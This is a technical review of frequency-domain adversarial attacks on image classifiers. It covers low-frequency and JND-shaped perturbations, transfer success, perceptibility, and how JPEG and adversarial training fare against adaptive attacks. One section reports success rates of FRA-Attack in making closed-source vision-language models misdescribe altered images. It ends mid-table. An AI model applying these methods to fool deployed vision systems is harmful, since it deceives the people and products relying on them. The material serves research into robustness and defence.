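By 2018, several groups had found that smooth perturbations could work better than unrestricted ones. Smooth perturbations also have fewer coefficients to choose, so the advantage might have come from either property. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by comparing four frequency masks that keep the same number of coefficients of the whole-image DCT. For a 299 × 299 image, one of their main settings keeps 128 × 128 = 16,384 coefficients per colour channel, or 18.3%.

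| Mask | Coefficients it keeps |
|---|---|
| Low | The lowest 128 frequencies in each direction |
| Middle | An L-shaped band from about frequency 191 to 230 |
| High | Everything outside the lowest 270 by 270, a strip about 29 wide |
| Random | About 29 randomly chosen rows and the matching columns |

The middle mask leaves out equal numbers of lower-frequency and higher-frequency coefficients. Since most coefficients have high frequencies, its band starts at 64% of the highest frequency.

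Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, an attack that had won a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It works like PGD but steps along a running sum of past gradients. They ran it on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, for one step or ten. The five defended targets were an adversarially trained network on its own and the same network behind the image processing from each of the competition's top four defences (a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of small shifts and rotations, and median smoothing). The four surrogates were one ordinary network, three ordinary networks together, one adversarially trained network, and three adversarially trained networks together. This gave 20 source-target pairs.

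Averaged over the 20 pairs, the low mask clearly beat the unrestricted attack. The other three masks always did worse than the low one and generally worse than no mask, so a smaller search space can't explain the gain. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, produced the same trends as the low mask, so the cosine waves aren't essential.

Low-frequency perturbations computed on the network behind the winning defence, the denoiser, fooled that network as often with the denoiser as without it. But all five targets share one network, so the 20 pairs are weaker evidence than 20 separate targets would be.

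### Where the advantage stops

The low mask did not improve transfer from ordinary networks to NASNet-Large, an undefended network. NASNet-Large and the defended networks were about equally vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, and differed greatly only when the perturbations were unrestricted. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences relied on perturbations being high-frequency, and that adversarial training had removed weaknesses at high frequencies but few at low ones. They leave open whether resistance to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to learn or whether the attacks used in training rarely produced them. Yin's heat maps of adversarially trained networks are consistent with Sharma and colleagues' conclusion.

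Targeted transfer to the defended networks failed with or without the mask, even at 32/255. And on CIFAR-10, where the target was an adversarially trained network, every restriction lowered the success of perturbations computed on the target itself or on another adversarially trained network:

| Frequencies kept in each direction | White-box | Transfer from another adversarially trained network |
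|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

With perturbations from an ordinary surrogate, the success rate was about 14% at every setting. The target network already mislabels 12.9% of unaltered images, so these attacks barely work and can't show what the mask does. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images lack the rich frequency spectrum of larger ones. Still, if the success rates include the images the network gets wrong anyway, the lowest 4 by 4 frequencies account for about a third of the white-box damage with only 1.6% of the coefficients.

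### Later tests of a blurred gradient

Newer results for the translation-invariant method (TI) show the same split between defended and undefended targets. TI weakens high frequencies by blurring the gradient before each step. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tried them on eight undefended networks. The momentum method succeeded on 63.7% of images on average, and TI on 53.5%. TI did worse on seven of the eight networks. On ResNet-101, for example, it succeeded on 75.2% of images, compared with 90.4% for the momentum method. On the eighth, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both methods scored 29.3%.

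Blurring helps against defended targets. *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a strong combined attack from Inception v3, with and without TI. Across nine defences, TI raised the average success rate from 73.8% to 79.3%. Against the adversarially trained network that Sharma and colleagues had used, it raised the rate from 64.8% to 77.9%.

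### Why smooth changes might transfer

The usual explanation is that a surrogate's gradient mixes directions shared with other networks and directions specific to the surrogate, and that the latter are mostly high-frequency.

A linear model shows when filtering would help. Let the surrogate's gradient be c + u and the target's be c + v, where c is the shared part and the private parts u and v are perpendicular to c and to each other. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by

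ε‖c‖² / √(‖c‖² + ‖u‖²).

Suppose the low band holds 4 units of shared energy and 1 of private energy, while the high band holds 1 shared and 15 private. With ε = 1, the full gradient raises the target's loss by 5/√21, or 1.09, while the low band alone raises it by 4/√5, or 1.79. Filtering out the high band therefore increases the effect on the target by 64%, but roughly halves the effect on the surrogate, from 4.58 to 2.24.

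If the high band holds 4 shared and 4 private units instead, the full gradient gives 8/√13, or 2.22, and filtering lowers transfer by 19%. This would be the case for two undefended networks, which also share weaknesses at high frequencies. A defended network responds little to high frequencies, so it shares fewer of those weaknesses with other networks.

In this model, the best filter multiplies each band by the shared fraction of its energy. The weights are 0.8 and 0.06 in the first example and 0.8 and 0.5 in the second. An attacker should therefore weaken the high frequencies, and remove them only if none of their energy is shared.

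There are reasons to expect each model's gradient to have high-frequency directions that other models don't share. The strided convolutions and pooling layers that leave checkerboard patterns in a gradient differ between designs. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, add that networks learn low frequencies early and then fit fine detail for much of their training, so a perturbation can easily overfit to the details one surrogate has learned. In *Season*, the gradient of ResNet-50 had 1.75 times as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones, compared with 0.88 times for ViT-B/16. The two networks therefore differ in how their gradient energy is distributed, but these ratios don't measure how much of the high-frequency gradient they share. Comparing the directions of the two gradients in each frequency band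 would test the explanation more directly.

Image processing could be a second cause. Shifting an image by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes of the finest pattern but hardly changes broad stripes. Defences that resize or shift an image therefore disrupt fine perturbations most. This can't explain the low mask's advantage against the adversarially trained network on its own.

### Altering the picture instead of filtering the gradient

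An attacker can also reduce overfitting by averaging gradients over many altered copies of the picture. Long and colleagues make the copies in DCT coefficients. Their spectrum simulation attack adds Gaussian noise ξ to the image and multiplies every coefficient by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5:

x̃ = Tᵀ(M ⊙ T(x + ξ)).

Here T is the whole-image DCT and M contains the random factors. The attack averages the gradients from 20 such copies before each step. By the chain rule, each copy contributes Tᵀ(M ⊙ Tg), where g is the network's gradient at the altered image. This has the same form as the masked gradient, but the factors average 1, so the attack doesn't favour any frequency. The averaging weakens the parts of the gradient that change from copy to copy.

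The attack improved transfer between undefended networks, which the low mask had failed to do. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the average success rates on five other networks were:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Momentum | 45.4% |
| Spectrum simulation | 56.7% |
| Best earlier attack in the comparison | 78.3% |
| Spectrum simulation with momentum | 83.9% |

Part of the gain over the momentum method may come from extra computation, since spectrum simulation uses 20 gradients per step instead of one. But the domain also matters, because success fell by 15 percentage points for this surrogate when Long and colleagues applied the random factors to pixels instead of DCT coefficients. Leaving the noise aside, the factors change the image by the same expected energy in either domain, one twelfth of the image's own. Applying them to coefficients mostly changes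 broad light and shade, whereas applying them to pixels produces grain. Success also rose with the size of the DCT blocks and was highest when the transform covered the whole image.

Qian and colleagues instead replace the high frequencies of each copy with those of pictures from other classes. As their formula is written, this also acts as a low-pass filter on the gradient, because the altered copy no longer depends on the original picture's high frequencies and the gradient with respect to them is zero. A softer version blends the two sets of high frequencies in random proportions, which halves the high-frequency gradient on average. When perturbations made on Inception v3 were tested on ResNet-50, full replacement succeeded on 80.7% of images and blending on 82.4%, compared with 40.3% for the momentum method. The small difference between the two versions suggests that removing the high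 frequencies completely has no advantage over weakening them.

### Smooth perturbations from an image decoder

*Latent Transfer Attack* encodes the image with Stable Diffusion's encoder, adjusts the compressed representation for 150 steps and decodes the result. It averages the loss over random resizings and crops. The resulting perturbations have most of their energy near zero frequency, even though the attack doesn't filter by frequency. The table compares the attack with two strong baselines that disrupt a network's intermediate features. All three use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

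| Target | P2FA | BFA | Latent Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 96.3% |
| VGG-16 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 92.8% |
| Inception v3 | 83.1% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.4% | 49.5% | 71.3% |
| Swin-T | 82.5% | 83.4% | 91.4% |

The smooth perturbations do better on the transformers, whose design is very different from the surrogate's, but on each convolutional network at least one baseline beats them. They also lead on defended targets, averaging 70.8% over five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best baseline.

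However, the attack penalises changes above 16/255 rather than forbidding them. If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the mean squared error grows, is at least 24.05 decibels. The attack averages 22.26 decibels, so a typical perturbation has about 1.5 times the maximum energy the limit would allow. An attack that strictly enforces the limit can't use this extra energy, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from it.

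More smoothing does not improve transfer either. Optimising the compressed representation without the other components gave 96.8% average success, and blurring the changes to it every ten steps reduced this to 82.0%. The blurring also made the perturbations smaller, which may explain part of the drop. IDATA also transferred slightly less well when it perturbed only the low wavelet band of a compressed representation.

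### A filtered gradient against commercial models

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* introduces FRA-Attack, which alters one picture to make a vision-language model describe it as if it were another. The attack uses three CLIP image encoders as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It succeeds if a language model judges the descriptions of the altered and target pictures to be similar enough.

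Before each step, the attack multiplies every DCT coefficient of the gradient by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. Halfway up, about 35% of the coefficient remains. The attack also matches high-frequency features of the altered image to those of the target image. This is compatible with the filter because "high-frequency" here describes features that change quickly from patch to patch, as measured by a DCT over the sequence of patches inside the encoder. These changes are still slow at the scale of pixels. With patches 16 pixels wide, the fastest change along a row completes only 7 cycles across a 224-pixel image, which can hold up to 112.

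The table shows success rates on 1,000 image pairs. M-Attack-V2 is the strongest baseline, run here without the optional step that retrieves extra target images.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack without the gradient filter | FRA-Attack without patch matching | Full FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 39.0% | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 76.8% |
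| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5% | 53.1% | 48.1% | 50.8% |

The filter raises the success rate by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude but lowers it by 2.3 on Gemini. The effect depends heavily on the filter's strength. In a smaller test with six models and 100 pairs, average success was 62.8% without a filter, 60.5% with an exponent of 0.5, 69.0% with 1.5 and 53.5% with 3. The drop at 0.5 is small enough to be chance.

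The paper lists as a limitation that the filter doesn't bring the same improvement with a single CLIP encoder. This seems to conflict with its explanation that the filter removes noise peculiar to the surrogates. If the filter does that, we would expect it to help most with a single surrogate, because averaging over three encoders already cancels some of that noise.

### The case for high frequencies

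Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that attacks should disrupt an image's texture and edges as well as its coarse content. Their attack, SAFER, suppresses the internal features that a surrogate model relies on, which it identifies by averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. To make the copies, it replaces some blocks with pieces of other images, then mixes the DCT spectrum with a rotated copy of itself.

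With Inception v3 as the surrogate, SAFER fooled Inception v4 on 87.2% of images and the transformer Swin-T on 59.0%. The best baselines reached 84.1% and 54.3%. In a separate test on Inception v4, mixing the spectrum alone raised success from 41.8% to 78.9%, replacing blocks alone raised it to 69.7%, and doing both raised it to 86.5%.

These results don't show that high-frequency perturbations transfer better, because SAFER scrambles only the copies used to choose the features and doesn't restrict the perturbation's frequencies. Features that still matter after the texture has changed are probably those that depend least on one surrogate's use of texture. If so, the gain is consistent with Qian's argument that overfitting lies in fine detail. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite approach for vision transformers and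 strengthens the middle and low frequencies, on the grounds that adapting only the high ones gives poor transfer.

Targeted attacks give the clearest example of useful high frequencies. *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) blurs the original picture, adds a pattern from a network trained to imitate the target class, and clips the result to the pixel budget. Attacks made using ResNet-50 caused DenseNet-121 to give the chosen wrong label for 80.1% of images, compared with 55.2% for an earlier trained generator and 0.4% for the momentum method. LFAA stands for "Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack", but only the blurred picture is restricted to low frequencies. The perturbation removes the picture's own fine detail and adds texture typical of the target class, so much of what carries over to the other network is high-frequency.

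## Can people see these perturbations?

People notice some adversarial perturbations and miss others with the same norm. The eye is more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others, and busy texture hides changes that would be visible in a clear sky. Several attacks use these facts to hide their perturbations. But most claims of invisibility rest on example pictures or computed scores, and few rest on ratings from viewers.

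### What the eye notices

Vision researchers measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, because visibility depends on how large a pattern appears to the viewer. For a person sitting 60 cm from a screen with 80 pixels per inch, one pixel spans about 0.03 degrees. The lowest-frequency AC wave along a row of an 8 by 8 block then has about 2 cycles per degree, and the highest-frequency wave has about 14.

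The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change in a coefficient that a viewer can detect. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, calculate one for each of the 64 block DCT coefficients. They use a formula that Ahumada and Peterson published in 1992 for image compression:

log₁₀ V = log₁₀(V_min / (r + (1 − r)cos²θ)) + K(log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_min)².

V is the smallest visible difference in luminance, f is the pattern's frequency, and f_min is the frequency the eye sees best. With Deng and Karam's settings, f_min is about 5.4 cycles per degree. K is positive, at about 2.9, so the threshold rises on both sides of f_min. The angle θ is 0 for vertical or horizontal stripes and 90 degrees for checkerboard-like patterns, which vary equally in both directions. Since r is 0.7, the threshold for these patterns is 43% higher than for stripes of the same frequency.

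To get the threshold for a coefficient, Deng and Karam multiply V by 255 and divide by 2αₖαₗ(L_max − L_min), where L_max and L_min are the screen's highest and lowest luminance. The table gives some results for a mid-grey background. Its last two columns give the size of each pattern in JNDs when the pattern's largest pixel change equals an L-infinity budget.

| Pattern | JND of the coefficient | Largest pixel change at one JND | JNDs at 4/255 | JNDs at 16/255 |
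|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (DC) | 17.3 | 2.2 steps | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| (0,1) | 12.2 | 2.1 steps | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| (0,3) | 3.9 | 0.7 steps | 5.9 | 24 |
| (0,7) | 12.6 | 2.2 steps | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| (7,7) | 34.4 | 8.3 steps | 0.5 | 1.9 |

With the same budget, the stripes of pattern (0,3) are twelve times as far above the threshold as the fine checkerboard (7,7).

These thresholds depend on the viewing distance. If the viewer moves to 30 cm from the picture or doubles its size, the threshold given by the formula falls from 34 to about 6 for (7,7) and rises for (0,1). Zooming in can therefore reveal a fine pattern that was invisible before.

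The picture underneath also matters. *Perception Improvement for Free* describes a model that sets a threshold for each pixel from two effects:

JND = TM + LA − 0.3 · min(TM, LA).

TM (texture masking) is large where the picture already has strong local changes, which make further changes harder to see. LA (luminance adaptation) depends on the local brightness. It is 17 brightness steps on black, 6 on white, and lower in between. The last term corrects for the overlap between the two effects. If texture alone would hide 10 steps and brightness alone 5, together they hide 13.5.

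### Low frequencies at two budgets

Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255 when the mask kept 128 or fewer of the 299 frequencies in each direction, though the subject of the picture was still recognizable. They considered the unrestricted perturbations imperceptible, even at 32/255. Under the viewing conditions described above, a mask of 128 extends to about 7 cycles per degree along a row, so it keeps the frequencies people see best and removes the ones they see worst.

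Maiya and colleagues report low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet and TinyImageNet images that people can't see. They were replying to a 2019 study of high-frequency components by Wang and colleagues, which claimed that low-frequency changes are visible and so defeat the purpose of an adversarial perturbation.

The two findings are compatible because Maiya's usual budget for these datasets was 4/255, which is a quarter of Sharma's and allows a sixteenth of the energy. Both groups judged visibility from example images. By the thresholds in the table, a low-frequency pattern that uses the whole 4/255 budget is still two to six times the JND on plain grey, so Maiya's claim may hold for textured photographs but fail for smooth ones.

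### A fixed threshold for each frequency

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. The standard method, UAP, limits every pixel change to 10 brightness steps. Deng and Karam adapted it to limit the change in each block DCT coefficient to twice that coefficient's just-noticeable difference (JND) instead. They computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 50,000 others.

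The 64 coefficients fall into 15 diagonal bands, where band *i* contains all coefficients with k + l = *i*. Bands 0 to 3 count as low, 4 to 10 as middle and 11 to 14 as high. Setting the thresholds to zero in one group keeps the perturbation out of that group. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes.

| Network | UAP | Middle only | Middle and high | All frequencies |
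|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The middle group did far better than the low or the high group alone, but it contains 44 of the 64 coefficients, while the other two contain 10 each. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a middle-frequency coefficient is more useful to an attacker than a low- or high-frequency one.

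Deng and Karam judged visibility from example pictures. The low-frequency pattern mostly left patches of false colour. The pattern combining middle and high frequencies was nearly invisible. The pattern with all frequencies was about as visible as UAP.

Thresholds of twice the JND may not guarantee invisibility. A change above one JND should be noticeable on a plain surface. The thresholds also apply to one coefficient at a time, but this attack can change all 64 in every block. If every coefficient reached its limit, the typical pixel change would be 23.5 steps, compared with at most 10 for UAP. So the higher fooling rates may partly come from larger perturbations.

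The finished patterns probably have less energy than that, because many high-frequency coefficients stay well below their limits. Many low-frequency coefficients reach their limits, which suggests the attack would change the low frequencies more if those limits were higher.

In a second study, *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020), Deng and Karam attacked networks that classify materials and surfaces. They multiplied the just-noticeable differences (JNDs) by a factor that changes smoothly between low and high frequencies. They had found that exceeding the high-frequency JNDs made the attack stronger without making it much more visible. On one texture collection, the average fooling rate was 85.6%, compared with 80.9% for a similar attack with a limit on pixel changes. On another, it was 74.3%, compared with 75.6%.

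### Thresholds that follow the picture

A universal perturbation has to work on every picture, so it can't take advantage of the texture in any one of them. The frequency structure-aware attack in *Perception Improvement for Free* calculates separate thresholds for each block of the picture under attack. It multiplies the eye's sensitivity at each frequency by a masking factor that depends on the block's own coefficients. Each of n steps then changes the picture's coefficients X by

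X ← X + (β/n) · J ⊙ G,

where J contains the thresholds, G is the gradient in coefficients, and β sets the overall strength. The published algorithm never clips the total change to J. The thresholds therefore determine how large the changes are relative to one another, but set no firm limit.

The new attacks add these thresholds to three existing transfer attacks: FGSM, the momentum method and the diverse inputs method, which randomly transforms the picture before computing each gradient. All perturbations were computed using Inception v3. The original attacks had a budget of 14 brightness steps, and β was chosen so that the new versions had about the same average success as the originals over six target networks. FSIMc is a computed similarity score with a maximum of 1. Viewers rated the pictures from 1 to 5.

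| Attack | Success, three ordinary targets | Success, three adversarially trained targets | FSIMc | Viewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0.762 | 1.79 |
| FGSM with DCT thresholds | 28.4% | 31.2% | 0.915 | 3.79 |
| Momentum | 49.2% | 28.0% | 0.815 | 2.12 |
| Momentum with DCT thresholds | 42.3% | 36.7% | 0.928 | 3.80 |
| Diverse inputs | 66.9% | 32.1% | 0.816 | 2.15 |
| Diverse inputs with DCT thresholds | 55.2% | 45.8% | 0.921 | 3.58 |

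The viewers clearly preferred the versions with DCT thresholds. A variant with pixel thresholds scored in between, from 2.88 to 3.17. The DCT thresholds raised success against adversarially trained networks but lowered it against ordinary ones, by nearly 12 percentage points for diverse inputs. Whether the improvement is "free", as the paper calls it, therefore depends on the choice of targets.

In a second comparison, the paper reduced the budgets of the original attacks until their FSIMc scores matched those of the new versions. The new versions then had success rates 10 to 13 percentage points higher.

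### Keeping the approximation band unchanged

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, use wavelets to keep the perturbation out of the smooth parts of a picture. Let φ(x) be the picture rebuilt from its level-1 Haar approximation band alone. Their attack, SSAH, minimises

λ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ + L_SSA.

The first term is the total change in the approximation band's contribution, and λ is 0.1. The second term makes the network's internal features less like those of the original picture and more like those of the most dissimilar picture in the same batch. The first term only penalizes changes to the approximation band, so small changes remain possible.

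The results below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. FID measures how much the altered images, as a set, differ from the originals in the features of another network, Inception v3, so lower is better.

| Attack | Success | L2 as reported | Low-frequency change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 54.97 | 17.41 | 45.51 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| SSAH without the low-frequency term | 98.56% | 2.34 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
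| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The reported L2 norm for PGD is impossible, since a budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image allows a norm of at most 12.2. Both columns of distances probably contain squared norms. If so, the low-frequency term reduced the approximation band's share of the perturbation's energy from 45% to 3% and lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point.

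SSAH's low value for low-frequency change is strong evidence that its constraint works as intended. It is weaker evidence that the constraint hides the perturbation, because SSAH minimises nearly the same quantity, so the value isn't an independent measure of invisibility. Luo and colleagues achieved most of the improvement in FID over the Carlini–Wagner attack before they added the low-frequency term.

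The JND formula partly supports the idea. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, the eye is most sensitive between waves 2 and 3 of a block, which lie in the approximation band. At 30 cm, the most visible frequency moves to about wave 5, among the details. The perturbations also gather at edges and in complex texture, where masking helps to hide them, as the main paper's example pictures show.

### Copying the picture's own spectrum

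Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025, allows perturbations at every frequency. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradient and then shapes its DCT coefficients. An envelope derived from the image's spectrum limits the perturbation at each frequency, so an image with a lot of fine texture can hide more fine noise than a smooth one.

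A typical photograph's spectrum falls with frequency, so limits that follow it allow the perturbation far more energy in broad shading than in grain. Luo and colleagues do the opposite and favour high frequencies. Strong image content can mask a change at the same frequency, but only in the same place. In a photograph of grass under a clear sky, limits taken from the whole picture would also allow grass-like texture in the sky, where the grass can't mask it.

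Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. Doshisha University reports, without giving figures, that IFAP's images were significantly closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing methods, and that they still fooled a wide range of networks. One of the measures, Freq_Cossim, compares the shape of the perturbation's spectrum with that of the picture, and IFAP should do well on it by design. The university calls the results more natural-looking, but mentions no ratings from viewers.

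### Can computed scores replace viewers?

Like the L2 norm, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) ignores frequency. Changing block coefficient (1,1) by 64 gives the same PSNR as changing coefficient (7,7) by 64, although the first change is about 10 just-noticeable differences and the second is about 2.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, so it is closer to what people see. Learned measures such as LPIPS compare features inside a trained network. The German organisation appliedAI argues that such perceptual measures are unsuitable for comparing attacks because adversarial samples can fool them too. This objection also applies to the LPIPS results for IDATA, the attack on wavelet bands inside a diffusion model. FID has a related weakness, since an invisible perturbation that disrupted Inception v3 would get a bad score.

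Researchers still rely on scores such as SSIM, LPIPS and FID, all of which *DASH* (2026) reports. *DASH* also notes that recent attacks build perceptual measures into their objectives. A good score on a measure that the attack optimised is weak evidence that people won't notice the change.

A similarity measure can fail even on the kind of image it was designed for. Deng and Karam used an index made for textures in their texture study, and in one case the best score went to an earlier attack that had visibly distorted the colours.

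Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, collected ratings from 60 people for 10,586 pairs of original and altered pictures. At least 15 people rated each pair. The raters first looked briefly at the two pictures and decided whether the difference was easy to detect. If it was, they rated how annoying it was. If not, they rated how imperceptible it was. Ordinary quality scales mostly measure visible damage and barely distinguish between faint perturbations.

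In one example, an FGSM image had a higher PSNR than an image from an attack that also shifts pixels (28.35 versus 27.36), but viewers gave it a lower score (0.33 versus 0.58). Higher is better for both measures. Liu and colleagues then trained a model to predict the viewers' ratings, and its predictions correlated with them at 0.984. But none of the 12 attacks in the collection was designed around frequency bands, so the model may be less accurate for perturbations built in DCT or wavelet coefficients.

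The structure-aware attack is unusual among frequency-based methods in having been tested on people, though the test was small. Ten volunteers each rated 50 pictures per attack, with two seconds to compare each one with its original. A rating of 5 meant almost imperceptible distortion, 4 slight and 3 acceptable. The average ratings of 3.58 to 3.80 mean that viewers typically noticed some distortion even in two seconds, although *Perception Improvement for Free* describes the results of its frequency attack as almost imperceptible.

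The same volunteers rated the ordinary momentum method 2.12, where 2 meant poor quality with disturbing artefacts. Its budget was 14 brightness steps, yet Sharma and colleagues had called the unrestricted version of this attack imperceptible at 16. Picture size may explain part of the disagreement, because fine noise is harder to see in a small figure. But the disagreement also shows that an author's impression of a few examples can be unreliable.

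## How well do compression, filtering and robust training stop them?

Compression and filtering stop many adversarial perturbations that weren't designed to survive them, but are much less effective against those that were. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, works better against attackers who account for the defense, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

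### What JPEG rounding keeps

JPEG separates brightness from colour, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the block DCT. It then divides each coefficient T(k, l) by a step size Q(k, l) and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the step size again, so the coefficient becomes

Q(k, l) · round(T(k, l) / Q(k, l)).

This rounding is called quantisation. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 16 for the DC coefficient and 99 for coefficient (7,7), the finest checkerboard. If a perturbation changes both coefficients from 0 to 42, the DC coefficient becomes 48, the nearest multiple of 16. Coefficient (7,7) goes back to 0, because 42 is less than half of 99. Most software scales this table to get the steps for other quality settings.

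| Quality | DC step | A DC change of 42 becomes | (7,7) step | A (7,7) change of 42 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 48 | 99 | 0 |
| 75 | 8 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 3 | 42 | 20 | 40 |

With a pixel budget of 8/255, pattern (7,7) can't survive JPEG compression at quality 50 on its own. Its coefficient can reach only about 33, and JPEG rounds it to zero below 49.5. Pattern (1,1) has the same limit, but its quantization step is only 12, so JPEG rounds 33 to 36.

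These examples start from zero, but JPEG rounds the picture and the perturbation together. Suppose the DC coefficients of a picture's blocks are spread evenly between multiples of 16, and a perturbation raises them all by 4. Three quarters of them still round to the same value, and one quarter round to a value 16 higher. The average rise is still 4, so a faint low-frequency change survives but is spread unevenly across the blocks. The high-frequency coefficients of photographs mostly lie near zero, far from the nearest rounding threshold, so a faint change there usually disappears.

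Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, measured how much of each coefficient's magnitude remains after compression at quality 50.

| Coefficients | Magnitude kept |
|---|---|
| DC | about 95% |
| Lowest AC and DC, k + l up to 2 | 80–90% |
| High frequencies overall | 56.5% |
| Highest corner, k + l of 10 or more | 15–20% |

The measurements come from only four face photographs, and a caption in the same paper gives 95% or more for the low frequencies. They also seem to be for the pictures' coefficients, and a perturbation's coefficients can be affected differently. But the order is consistent with the step sizes.

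### Attacking through the rounding

Quantisation also hides the gradient. After a tiny change, a coefficient almost always rounds to the same multiple as before, so the slope of the rounding function is zero nearly everywhere. An attacker who runs PGD through JPEG therefore gets a zero gradient, and the attack fails however fragile the network is.

Attackers usually get around this with the straight-through estimator. They apply the exact rounding when computing the network's output, but compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If rounding changes a DC coefficient from 42 to 48, the network uses 48, while the gradient passes back to the original 42.

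Fardin and colleagues used this method to make perturbations that should stop an image generator from learning a person's face. They compressed most of the intermediate images during the search, starting at quality 95 and gradually extending the range down to 50. Their survival score compares the perturbation before and after compression:

√(cosine similarity × size ratio),

where the size ratio can't exceed 1. The score rose from about 35% to 91.3%. Without the square root, that is a rise from 12% to 83%. The spectrum of one finished perturbation had most of its energy at low and middle frequencies. It is less clear how well the perturbations protect anyone, because the paper measured the generator's loss on those four photographs and did not test whether the generator failed to learn the faces.

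An attack that accounts for the defence in this way is called adaptive. A test without one measures only how well the defence works against an attacker who ignores it. Such an attacker is in effect making a transfer attack, with the undefended network as the surrogate and the defended one as the target.

Researchers proposed JPEG compression as a defence in 2016 and 2017. Feature distillation, a version of JPEG with quantisation step sizes chosen to remove perturbations, followed in 2018. A 2019 defence combined wavelet denoising with super-resolution, which adds detail while enlarging an image. In 2020, Niu and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using PGD to attack a ResNet-152 classifier.

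| Defence | Unaltered images | Budget 1/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 63.7% | 27.1% |
| Feature distillation | 75.1% | 61.8% | 19.6% |
| Wavelet denoising and super-resolution | 74.2% | 43.8% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 45.4% | 45.3% | 44.8% |

The adversarially trained network loses almost no accuracy as the budget grows eightfold, which suggests that the attacker computed these perturbations on the undefended network. If so, every result in the table, including JPEG's apparent usefulness at the smallest budget, comes from an attack that ignored the defences. Even this attack defeated wavelet denoising at 8/255.

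In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested feature distillation under adaptive attack, using the straight-through estimator. They placed this compression defence in front of an adversarially trained network that detects people in images. Feature distillation lowered the network's average detection score across six attacks from 53.57% to 49.07%. The score fell on all six, and it also fell by six points on unaltered images. Four of the attacks used printed patches or clothing patterns with large blocks of colour, which JPEG could hardly remove. The other two used faint pixel changes, the kind of perturbation feature distillation was designed to counter, but the score fell even more on those.

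### Two low-frequency attacks with opposite results

A low-frequency perturbation should survive JPEG well, and in the boundary attack by Guo and colleagues it did. They attacked one ResNet-50 that compressed every incoming image at quality 75 and another that reduced each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. After 30,000 queries, the low-frequency attack had reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 in both cases, while the pixel version had made no progress. They started only from photographs that the network still classified correctly after the processing, so errors caused by the defence didn't count as successes.

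Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, got almost the opposite result with SimBA-DCT, the query attack that adds one cosine wave at a time. They used each of four attacks to make 150 images meant to get a ResNet-152 to classify a cat as a dog, then compressed the images. The table shows how far the network's confidence in "dog" fell after compression.

| Attack | Median loss | Images losing less than 0.3 | Images losing less than 0.05 |
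|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels | 0.50 | 4.00% | 2.00% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.50 | 4.67% | 1.33% |
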